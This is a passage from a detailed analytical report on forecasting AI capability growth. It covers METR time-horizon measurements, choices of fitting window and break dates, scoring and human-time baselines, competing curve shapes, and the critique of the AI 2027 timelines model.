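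The later analyses also used different models, so the short window may not explain all of the difference. Amodei and Hernandez followed the largest training runs, including AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program near the end of their window that used far more computation than most systems of its day. Sevilla and colleagues found that the computation used to train the largest models since late 2015 had doubled only about every ten months, so the choice of models could change the estimated doubling time about as much as the choice of dates. To separate the two effects, an analyst has to change the window and the rule for including models one at a time.

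The effect of the start date can also depend on which company's models are included. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, splits this trend by company and finds that the 2024 speedup was confined to OpenAI's models, which then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models also began to improve about twice as fast, but in late 2025. A trend fitted from 2024 would therefore capture OpenAI's faster period but mix Anthropic's slower and faster periods. Multiplying the two companies' speedups to conclude that the frontier now moves four times as fast as before would also be wrong.

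nostalgebraist suspected that both breaks had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. Many people instead attributed Anthropic's speedup to AI agents helping with its research. The difference matters for a forecast, because a training method that each company adopts once gives less reason to expect further speedups than research that keeps getting faster.

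### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. Here the text came from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss would fall as much in about six months as it did from 2022 to February 2026.

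The factor of seven is less certain than the fact that loss fell faster. Its denominator, the earlier decline, is small. If that decline had been 0.032 a year instead of 0.022, the ratio would be about five, and at 0.012 it would be about 13. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll.

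gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objected that METR had left out the most ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then have combined that backlog with computing power it had not yet put to use. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) had already mentioned reports that larger pretraining runs were giving disappointing returns or were hard to carry out, which fits this account.

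If gw is right, progress that OpenAI would normally have spread over several years arrived late, making the early slope too low and the recent one too high. The two periods should then be treated as one. Averaged from 2022 to the autumn of 2026, the decline in loss is roughly 0.04 a year, about twice the old rate and a quarter of the new one. gw didn't claim to have proved this, only that it was the best explanation so far. Several more models with loss still falling at the new rate would be strong evidence against it.

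Anthropic's data give the backlog explanation some support. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's loss curve in December. By Techkoll's account, METR found that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different text, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. METR also found no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index. Someone forecasting those scores therefore has little reason to start the fitting window in February 2026 just because OpenAI's loss began falling faster then.

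### Choosing a break after seeing the data

An analyst who picks a date by finding the bend in a chart and then tests for a change on that date will find too many breaks. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* checked whether two joined lines fitted METR's data better than one, on the reasoning that the change was a fluke if they didn't. A reader replied that two lines always fit better, because the extra parameter can at least bring the line closer to the last point. Searching for a date makes this problem worse. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false break 40% of the time. Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

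A fair test has to repeat the search on data with no break. The analyst generates thousands of artificial series from a single straight line, with the same dates and scatter as the real data, and finds the best break in each. The real break counts as evidence only if it improves the fit more than nearly all of these false ones. Econometricians have also published thresholds for the best of many candidate dates. In the standard case with one changing coefficient, the 5% threshold is about 8.7, compared with 3.8 for a single date chosen in advance.

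Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* chose its break dates with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a curve for each extra parameter. With 13 data points and two extra parameters (the date and the new slope), a break has to reduce the squared error by about a third to improve the score. Epoch AI also compared the curves on data they had not been fitted to, which is a better guide to how well they will forecast. Three of its four measures showed a speedup. A single line fitted best on the fourth, an index based on WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

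Even when the speedup looks real, its date remains uncertain. Epoch AI put the break in time horizons in October 2024, six months later than the break in the ECI, and found that growth was only 40% faster afterward. METR's revised trend fitted from January 2024 is more than twice as steep as its trend fitted from 2019.

An analyst who refuses to allow a break without strong evidence is also making a choice, which is to assume that the old rate still holds. In the earlier example with two frontier models a year, suppose growth sped up by 50% 18 months ago. Even an analyst who knew the exact date would find a statistically significant change only about a third of the time. An analyst who waits for significance would therefore usually still be forecasting at the old rate. How much evidence to require depends on how common an analyst thinks such changes are, and analysts can reasonably disagree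 about that before they look at the chart.

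## What is measured and how it becomes a score

Every point on a trend line is an estimate that depends partly on the analyst's choices. In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. With a success threshold of 80% instead of 50%, the same test results gave about 70 minutes. With a slightly different curve, the 50% horizon fell to about 8 hours 20 minutes.

How a measurement or scoring choice affects a forecast depends on whether it shifts the level of the trend or changes its slope. A choice that affects strong models more than weak ones changes the slope, which usually matters more for distant dates.

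### The success threshold

In the 2025 results of Kwa and colleagues, raising the threshold to 80% made horizons four to six times shorter but barely changed the doubling time, so it looked like a pure level shift. With a fivefold drop, models reach any given horizon 2.3 doublings later, or about 16 months.

The agreement between the two doubling times is weaker evidence than it looks, because both horizons come from the same fitted curve:

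$$h_{80} = h_{50} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here *β* is the steepness of the curve. With *β* = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with *β* = 0.86 it is a fifth. If every model had the same *β*, the two horizons would necessarily have the same doubling time. METR fits a separate *β* for each model, but each curve still has only two parameters, too few to fit its top and bottom separately. One of the 2025 paper's main authors, writing for METR, pointed out that a model's 80% horizon can fall because the model got better at tasks it rarely completes.

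For Opus 4.6, the gap between the two horizons was about tenfold, compared with the usual fivefold. The wider gap may come mostly from how the curve was fitted, because it was again about fivefold when METR fitted all models with one shared steepness. If the usual gap had really grown from fivefold to tenfold, the 80% horizon would have fallen another doubling behind, and the choice of threshold would now affect the slope of the trend.

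A model can succeed every time on some tasks at its 50% horizon and fail every time on others of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR can't measure horizons at that level. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, but it has no direct evidence for this.

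### A different benchmark

The choice of benchmark can change the slope a great deal. On METR's own tasks, the doubling time for 2024 models was 143 days. When Kwa and colleagues applied the same method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source software projects, they got about 70 days.

Much of that difference probably comes from the human times. Annotators of SWE-bench Verified estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours learning the code, and sorted the issues into four ranges. Kwa and colleagues converted each range into a single time, such as 3.9 minutes for "under 15 minutes" and 120 minutes for "one to four hours". As a check, they had contractors attempt six of the issues. Four from the shortest range took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33. Two from the one-to-four-hour range averaged 132 minutes.

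The annotations were therefore about eight times too low for the easy issues and nearly right for the harder ones. This lowers the horizons of weak models much more than those of strong ones. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon rose from 6.4 to 39 minutes on METR's tasks, a sixfold increase, and from 50 seconds to 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, a 62-fold increase.

An error of this size could explain the whole difference in doubling times. The contractors' times for the two groups of issues differ by a factor of 4, and the annotated times differ by a factor of 31. On a logarithmic scale, the annotated gap is about 2.5 times as large, which would make a true doubling time of 143 days look like 58. Six issues are too few to trust the exact figure, but any error in human time that varies with the length of the task will change the slope.

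Other changes in subject matter have mostly shifted the level of the trend. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends at very different levels, though the data were often weaker than for software.

Messiness also seems to lower AI success rates more than it slows their improvement. Kwa and colleagues checked their longer tasks for 16 features of real work, such as a changing environment or unclear scoring. Each feature lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half. No task had more than 8 of the features, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15, so the trend for very messy work is unknown.

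In some areas, a time horizon may not be a sensible measure. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance software job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, didn't correlate with AI success on its SWE-Lancer benchmark. METR's researcher could not explain why. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that the time a task takes people poorly predicts AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If longer tasks aren't reliably harder for AI, small changes in the success rate can produce huge changes in the horizon.

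### Whose time sets the scale

METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of its code, but that comparison covers only four issues. Three of them took a maintainer 5 minutes each and a contractor 69, 81 and 93 minutes. The fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before METR could use it.

If the ratio were the same for tasks of every length, switching to maintainers' times would be a level shift, lowering horizons by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 16 to 28 months at the 207-day pace. But the ratio was smallest for the issue that took the maintainer longest. Contractors may need a fairly fixed amount of time to get started, which makes up less of the total on longer tasks. METR staff watched recordings of contractors and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors often spent a quarter to three quarters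 of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If so, using maintainers' times would shorten the measured times of short tasks proportionally more than those of long ones, and the doubling time would get shorter, as it did on SWE-bench Verified.

The AI models' results on these issues fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. For one issue, a maintainer added simple comments to ten files in under five minutes, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed to complete it in about 30 attempts. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer, rather than for someone who already knows the project. Someone forecasting when AI could replace experienced staff on their own code should start from a shorter task length.

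The contractors who set METR's scale had a time horizon of only about an hour and a half when scored in the same way as the AI models, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues considered this horizon artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early. An analyst who defined the milestone as "matches METR's contractors" would still place it almost seven doublings before the one-month horizon, or nearly four years earlier if the horizon doubles every 207 days. OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, would already have passed that milestone in 2025.

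Errors in human time that affect all tasks equally have little effect on the trend. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely change doubling times. An untested risk is that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, had raised the related concern that most of the long tasks have only estimated times, so a systematic error in those estimates could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

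### Grading the attempts

When Kwa and colleagues used graded scores directly instead of converting them into passes and fails, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose from about one hour to nearly two. They thought this overstated recent models' horizons, because an average score of 0.5 is easier to reach than human-level performance half the time. Using graded scores directly probably also made the trend too steep, since long tasks are more likely to have graded scores and mainly affect the strongest models.

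The program that runs the AI model can also affect the score. In January 2026 METR replaced its own software, Vivaria, with a widely used alternative called Inspect. On the old tasks, the switch lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164, so the ratio between them grew from 13 to 27. Some of this was random variation between runs, though METR found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with Vivaria. On the revised tasks, the two programs gave nearly identical horizons for the three models that METR compared, including GPT-4o and o3.

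### The wording of survey questions

The wording of a survey question can directly change the forecast date. A clear example is the 2023 survey that Grace and colleagues published in 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some respondents were asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were asked about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation. The median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labor.

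A gap of 69 years is hard to justify, because an occupation consists of tasks. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able, or very nearly able, to do every job. Both questions asked what would be feasible, so slow adoption by employers can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that people who were asked about labour had first considered particular occupations, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have made the obstacles more vivid.

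New evidence also shifted the answers to the two wordings by different amounts. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, while the median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Both surveys predate the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026 and are no longer a good guide to current expert opinion. But forecasters who use any survey still have to decide which definition matches the event they are forecasting, and that decision can matter more than everything else in the forecast.

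### METR's audit of its scoring

METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's passes and fails. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, describes the curve as a useful summary rather than an account of how an AI's reasoning breaks down. In March 2026, after finding the regularization mistake, METR published an audit of how much this curve and other scoring choices mattered.

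The mistake was a penalty on steep curves. METR's software scored each combination of horizon and steepness by how well it matched a model's results, minus a penalty proportional to *β*². Statisticians often use such penalties to stop a curve from following random noise, but METR had no good reason to flatten these curves. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its curve crosses 50% near the long end of the suite, and flattening the curve moves that crossing towards even longer tasks. For a weak model, the crossing is near the short end and moves towards even shorter tasks. The correction was up to 20% for recent models and smaller for earlier ones, so the penalty had made growth look slightly faster than it was.

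Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve, even without a penalty. The software fits the curve that makes the observed results most probable, and each failure worsens the fit by the negative logarithm of the predicted chance of failure. That is 6.9 for a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% and 0.69 for a task with a predicted rate of 50%, so one failure on a trivial task counts as much as ten on tasks of middling difficulty. Flattening the curve accommodates such a failure with the least damage to the overall fit, and it raises a strong model's 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon. When METR counted Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as successes, the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell.

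METR tried eleven alternatives to its usual curve. Some gave all models the same steepness or assumed that even the best model fails 0.5% of the time on trivial tasks. Others used curves that allow for more failures on easy tasks, or replaced the fixed formula with local averages of the data. For Opus 4.6, results from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% threshold and 2 at the 80% threshold. Results for most other models varied less.

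To see which curves predicted best, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted each model's results on it. The version with the same steepness for every model did best on both of METR's measures of error, so estimating a separate steepness for each model seems to add more noise than information. The shared-steepness version also gave Opus 4.6 a horizon about 30% shorter than the official one.

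Noise in the human times is harder to correct. METR estimated that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the tasks that appear longest, just as the top scorers on a test are more likely to have been lucky. This inflates the 50% horizons of models whose horizons are close to the longest tasks in the suite. Noise also lowers all models' 80% horizons.

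METR couldn't remove the noise, so it estimated what the horizon would be without it. It created 200 noisier copies of the data at each of several noise levels, measured how the horizon rose with the noise, and extended that relationship back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon by 36%. The method is shaky because it extrapolates into a range with no data. Adding as much noise as METR thought the data already contained sometimes had no effect on Opus 4.6's horizon and sometimes more than doubled it. METR could not rule out a true reduction anywhere between 0 and 60%. A simpler check, which counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours long, lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%.

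The table shows METR's results for Opus 4.6 under four of the curves. The figures before correction are calculated from METR's percentage changes and are approximate.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 50%, corrected for noise | 80% horizon | 80%, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's usual curve | 11.9 hours | 7.6 hours | 70 min | 76 min |
| Same, with 0.5% failures on trivial tasks | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 77 min | 85 min |
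| Same steepness for all models | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 96 min | 90 min |
| Weibull survival curve | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 68 min | 74 min |

The noise correction brings the curves much closer together. Sharing the steepness alone lowers the horizon by 30%, and correcting for noise alone lowers it by 36%. If these effects were independent, applying both would leave a horizon of about 5.3 hours. Applying both leaves 7.9 hours, so the two corrections mostly address the same problem and an analyst can't multiply their separate effects.

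### Which way the alternatives point

Most of the alternatives in the audit lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, and many raised their 80% horizons. Nearly all of these changes occurred because METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours and few close to that length, so very little data constrained the long end of the curve for the best models. Anything that made the curve too flat then raised the 50% horizon.

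The results still stayed within METR's wide confidence intervals. But an interval can contain every alternative estimate and still be centred too high. When most reasonable changes to the analysis lower the estimate, the official figure for a recent model is probably somewhat high.

One important change, counting people's failed attempts, had the opposite effect and raised time horizons in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. The audit left this out because it would have required a different kind of statistical model. The direction of the audit's results is therefore clearer than the direction of METR's total error.

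These scoring choices affect the newest models most, so they can make recent growth look too fast. The largest cut METR found from using a reasonable alternative curve lowered the horizon by 35%, or 0.6 of a doubling. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is more than 14 doublings above GPT-2's and between seven and eight above the first GPT-4's. Lowering only the newest point would therefore change the long-run trend very little, but it could noticeably lengthen the doubling time measured over a year or so with only a handful of models.

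METR's auditor thought that the selection of tasks, such as whether to include the public ones, created more uncertainty than any of these choices. But dropping the very short tasks changed the results by less than 10%, as did weighting all tasks equally.

### Human time and difficulty for AI

METR's curves share an assumption that the audit left largely untested, which is that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested it in October 2026 with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Their first statistical model replaces the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve *f*:

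$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta\, f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $p_j(t)$ is the chance that AI model *j* completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and $\alpha_j$ is that model's ability. The curve *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and it can rise or stay level but never fall. METR had tried splines in its audit without much success, but it had fitted a separate one to each AI model. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a single *f* to all 26 models, which gave them far more data to estimate its shape.

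Their second statistical model comes from item-response theory, which test designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students at the same time. Each task has a hidden difficulty that depends on how long it takes humans, the family it belongs to and the task itself. Two tasks that both take an hour can therefore differ in difficulty.

It also accounts for the tendency of an AI's repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would have been all passes or all fails, but 83% were. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

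The fitted curve *f* is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is flat, so a small gain in ability can move a model's time horizon across most of that range.

To check that the extra flexibility was worthwhile, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They compared the predictions on 12 measures, combining four ways of scoring a prediction with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both of their statistical models did better on all 12 than the version with a shared steepness, which did better than METR's usual curve on 11. The evidence comes from pooling the AI models, because the improvement for most individual AI models was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

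Much of the gain came from six models, mostly from the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% intervals, so scoring choices can move an estimate beyond those intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The reanalysis therefore changes the path from 2023 to 2025 more than the level from which a forecaster would now extrapolate.

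Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the exponential rise. None of the statistical models use release dates, so the pattern over time comes from the AI models' results rather than from an assumption about growth. They also plotted the abilities $\alpha_j$ without converting them back into human time. After they rescaled the abilities to fit METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, the two matched almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 0.996 (1 would be an exact match). Because of that rescaling, the match can't confirm the doubling time, but it does support a steady rise in ability and suggests that the flat stretch didn't create the overall trend.

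The relationship between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI may change beyond the longest tasks in the suite. If day-long and week-long tasks were equally hard for AI, time horizons could jump from a day to a week with little improvement in ability. If difficulty rose sharply instead, horizons could stall while models kept improving. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the usual straight-line fit would not detect either change. This became a practical problem in November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues extended METR's measurements to much longer tasks.

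## Which curve is carried into the future

At least four types of curve fit METR's time horizons about equally well, but they give very different forecasts. In a 2026 reanalysis, three of them reached a horizon of 125 years between December 2029 and July 2032, while the fourth levelled off and almost never reached it. The choice of curve type, or functional form, therefore depends partly on the analyst's judgement about how AI progress works.

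### Why equally good fits separate later

A slight bend in a trend is hard to see within the data but grows quickly beyond them. Suppose that, on a logarithmic scale, horizons really follow a line with a small upward bend:

$$\log_2 h = a + bt + ct^2$$

Here *h* is the time horizon, *t* is the time from the middle of the fitting window and *c* is the size of the bend. If models come out at even intervals over a window of length *L*, the best straight line has a slope of *b* and misses the curve by

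$$\text{gap}(t) = c\left(t^2 - \frac{L^2}{12}\right)$$

The gap between the line and the curve is *cL*²/6 at the end of the window and 13*cL*²/6, thirteen times as large, one full window later. If the two differ by a quarter of a doubling at the last data point, their horizons are only 19% apart, far less than the uncertainty in any recent model's horizon. One full window later, the horizons differ by a factor of 9.5.

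### Four curves through METR's data

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Moss fitted four curves to the results from METR's revised tasks, using a Bayesian form of item-response theory. A Bayesian method starts with assumptions about which values are plausible and updates them using the data.

In Moss's linear version, ability rises in a straight line, so time horizons grow exponentially, doubling every 4.3 months. In the quadratic version, growth keeps speeding up. In the power-law version, growth can speed up or slow down. The saturating version is an S-curve with a ceiling.

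Moss estimated how well each curve would predict results left out of the fit, and found the differences too small to choose between the curves. The table shows when three of the curves reach two milestones at 50% success, with 95% intervals. The saturating curve almost never reaches either milestone.

| Trend | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
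| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

Going from one month to 125 years requires between ten and eleven doublings. These take 46 months under the linear trend, 29 under the power law and 25 under the quadratic trend. The gap between the earliest and latest central dates therefore grows from 10 months at the first milestone to 31 months at the second.

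Each interval is calculated on the assumption that its curve is right. At both milestones, the linear trend's interval excludes the central dates of the other two curves. A forecaster who published only the linear result would give very low odds to dates that follow from equally good fits. Moss also thinks all the intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

A METR researcher replied that Moss had left out METR's older data, which go back to GPT-2 in 2019. They guessed that a straight line and a power law with a slight upward bend would fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older data, the four curves' scores moved even closer together, but none fitted the longer history very well because the trend has a visible kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Other replies from METR staff mostly concerned Moss's stricter definition of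 80% success, which delays the dates by 10 to 20 months whichever curve one uses.

The kink in 2024 connects the choice of curve to the choice of window, because the faster progress since then can support two different curves. An analyst who thinks growth switched to a new steady rate that year would extend a straight line from there, while one who thinks growth has been speeding up all along would extend the upward curve.

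Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The estimate of that date barely moved from the starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. Moss summed up the choice of curve as "Your priors rule here", meaning that the forecast depends mainly on what the analyst believed beforehand. Averaging the curves wouldn't avoid this, because the analyst would still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

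### An S-curve with its midpoint in 2025

Exponential growth has to end at some point, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts. Its example is an epidemic, in which total cases grow exponentially until the disease has reached most people and then flatten out. The difficulty for forecasters is knowing when the growth will end.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that AI may already be past the steepest part of an S-curve. They used METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted

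$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

Here *d* is the release date, *σ* is the S-shaped function from METR's method and *γ* is the ceiling. The other two parameters set the steepness of the curve and the date of its midpoint, or inflection point. The horizon grows faster each month until that date and more slowly each month after it. The fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. Ge and colleagues offered this curve as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast, and considered continued exponential growth plausible too.

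The result depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured error. METR's trend line minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% miss counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. A 20% miss is then an error of 27 minutes for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 137 minutes, and less than half a second for GPT-2. After squaring, the miss for GPT-5 counts about 17 million times as much.

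Ge and colleagues gave no figure for the ceiling, but it can be estimated roughly. An S-curve with the same midpoint that passes through o1 (39 minutes in December 2024) and GPT-5 (137 minutes in August 2025) levels off at about 3 hours 40 minutes. This curve fits the early models very badly. It gives the first GPT-4 a horizon of 15 seconds, while Nguyen and Fithian put it at four minutes, and it gives GPT-2 less than a ten-thousandth of a second instead of two seconds. But neither miss is larger than about four minutes, so they add very little to the squared error in the raw horizon.

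Ge and colleagues compared the curves by mean squared error, and the S-curve fitted much better than METR's exponential, at 27 against 340. But they had chosen the S-curve's parameters to minimise this error, while METR had minimised a different measure. The S-curve also has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison wasn't fair.

Logarithms suit these data better, because the uncertainty in a time horizon is roughly proportional to its length. An estimate of two hours can easily be off by an hour, unlike an estimate of two seconds. Using squared error in hours has much the same effect as choosing a very short fitting window, because the last few of the 15 models on the chart determine almost the whole curve.

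Newer models soon passed the ceiling. In December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its results page with a horizon of nearly five hours. That result alone was weak evidence because its interval was wide, but METR (2026) later estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

The later figure comes from the revised tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion would put it at about 5 hours 40 minutes, still less than half of Opus 4.6's horizon and below the 7 hours 11 minutes that METR got for Opus 4.6 from its private tasks alone. By May 2026 METR had placed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview above 16 hours. A later version of the S-curve paper for the ICML conference, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, still claimed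 that the inflection point had already passed.

### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also had a more elaborate model, which newer results don't refute as easily. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the abilities of base models and one for the gains from training models to reason. Its inflection point for base models was in November 2024, and the one for reasoning was still ahead, in June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's trend until July 2026 and then flattens.

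In this model, abilities multiply, so a new technology can keep overall growth going as an old one runs out. That would explain why progress has looked exponential. On this view, anyone who extends METR's line is betting that breakthroughs will keep arriving, which is a fair description. Ge and colleagues accepted that breakthroughs had been common over the past decade.

Their mathematical proof fits METR's data less well. It assumes a fixed set of technologies that are all improving from the start, so overall growth slows each time one passes its inflection point. But the growth METR measured has sped up, and Moss's power-law curve, which could have shown a slowdown, bent upward. Growth speeds up only if a new technology arrives partway through, as reasoning does in the version Ge and colleagues fitted to the data.

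METR's results from November 2026 show continued exponential growth on tasks with checkable answers, which is also evidence against a plateau that began in the summer. They don't rule out a later plateau, because an analyst could refit the S-curve to the newer horizons and get a higher ceiling and a later midpoint.

### METR's reason for keeping a straight line

METR uses an exponential partly because it has only two parameters. When Kwa and colleagues chose it in 2025, they had 12 frontier models, and a straight line on the logarithmic scale accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the models' horizons. They also tried linear growth in hours and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but both fitted poorly.

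Curves with more parameters were rejected because they would probably overfit, meaning they would follow the noise in the data and predict worse. The early part of an S-curve also looks just like an exponential, so METR warns that small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. Newer models quickly passed one such ceiling, estimated at under four hours.

This argument is sound as a reason to distrust a ceiling estimated from early data, but weaker as a reason to expect growth to remain exponential. Moss's three-parameter curves predicted left-out results about as well as the straight line did, so the extra parameter didn't clearly cause overfitting. Kwa and colleagues themselves expected horizons to grow faster than exponentially if developers eventually build an AI that can do everything human experts can. Such a system could complete tasks of any length,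 so its time horizon would be infinite.

### The superexponential curve in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project built this idea into the timelines model it published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. The model estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding of the company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. In the simpler of the model's two versions, the forecasters extended the 80% time horizon from 15 minutes to a threshold they had chosen. They also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research.

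They gave a weight of 45% to a "superexponential" path, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the second takes about 4.1 months and the third about 3.6. The total time for *n* doublings is

$$T_n = 4.5 \times \frac{1-0.9^n}{1-0.9} \text{ months}$$

As *n* increases, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite less than four years after the start, even without counting any help from AI in research.

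In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, arguing that the curve's shape was one of the main influences on the result and that the forecasters had given little reason for choosing it. The forecasters hadn't included any uncertainty about the 10% figure, although it was among the most influential numbers in the model.

The 45-month limit is also the same for any starting horizon. As titotal pointed out, an AI could start with a horizon of a nanosecond and need to reach one of a trillion years, and the curve would still get there before the end of 2029. A Reddit user lowered the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

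titotal then fitted two different superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three parameters. Both followed the past closely. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a few months. Even the model's "exponential" option really grew faster than exponentially, because the assumed boost from AI research came on top of it.

The criticism of the curve applies less to the second version of the model, which the forecasters preferred. That version used the curve only up to a lower threshold, then added separate estimates of how long it would take to overcome other obstacles. titotal found that changing the probability of superexponential growth had little effect on its results, but objected that the forecasters had guessed many of the other numbers.

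### The forecasters' reply

The AI Futures Project accepted some of the criticism and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Fixing one error in how the simpler version's code handled AI's effect on research speed delayed the median date by nine months. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, plus a few of the group's own, moved the median under Eli Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 dropped from about 55% to about 30%.

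But the group defended its use of judgement, arguing that there isn't enough evidence to forecast advanced AI from data alone, so the alternative to an imperfect model is intuition without one. People also have to make decisions in the meantime. Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over decades. Ignoring AI in that decision amounts to assuming its effects are far away.

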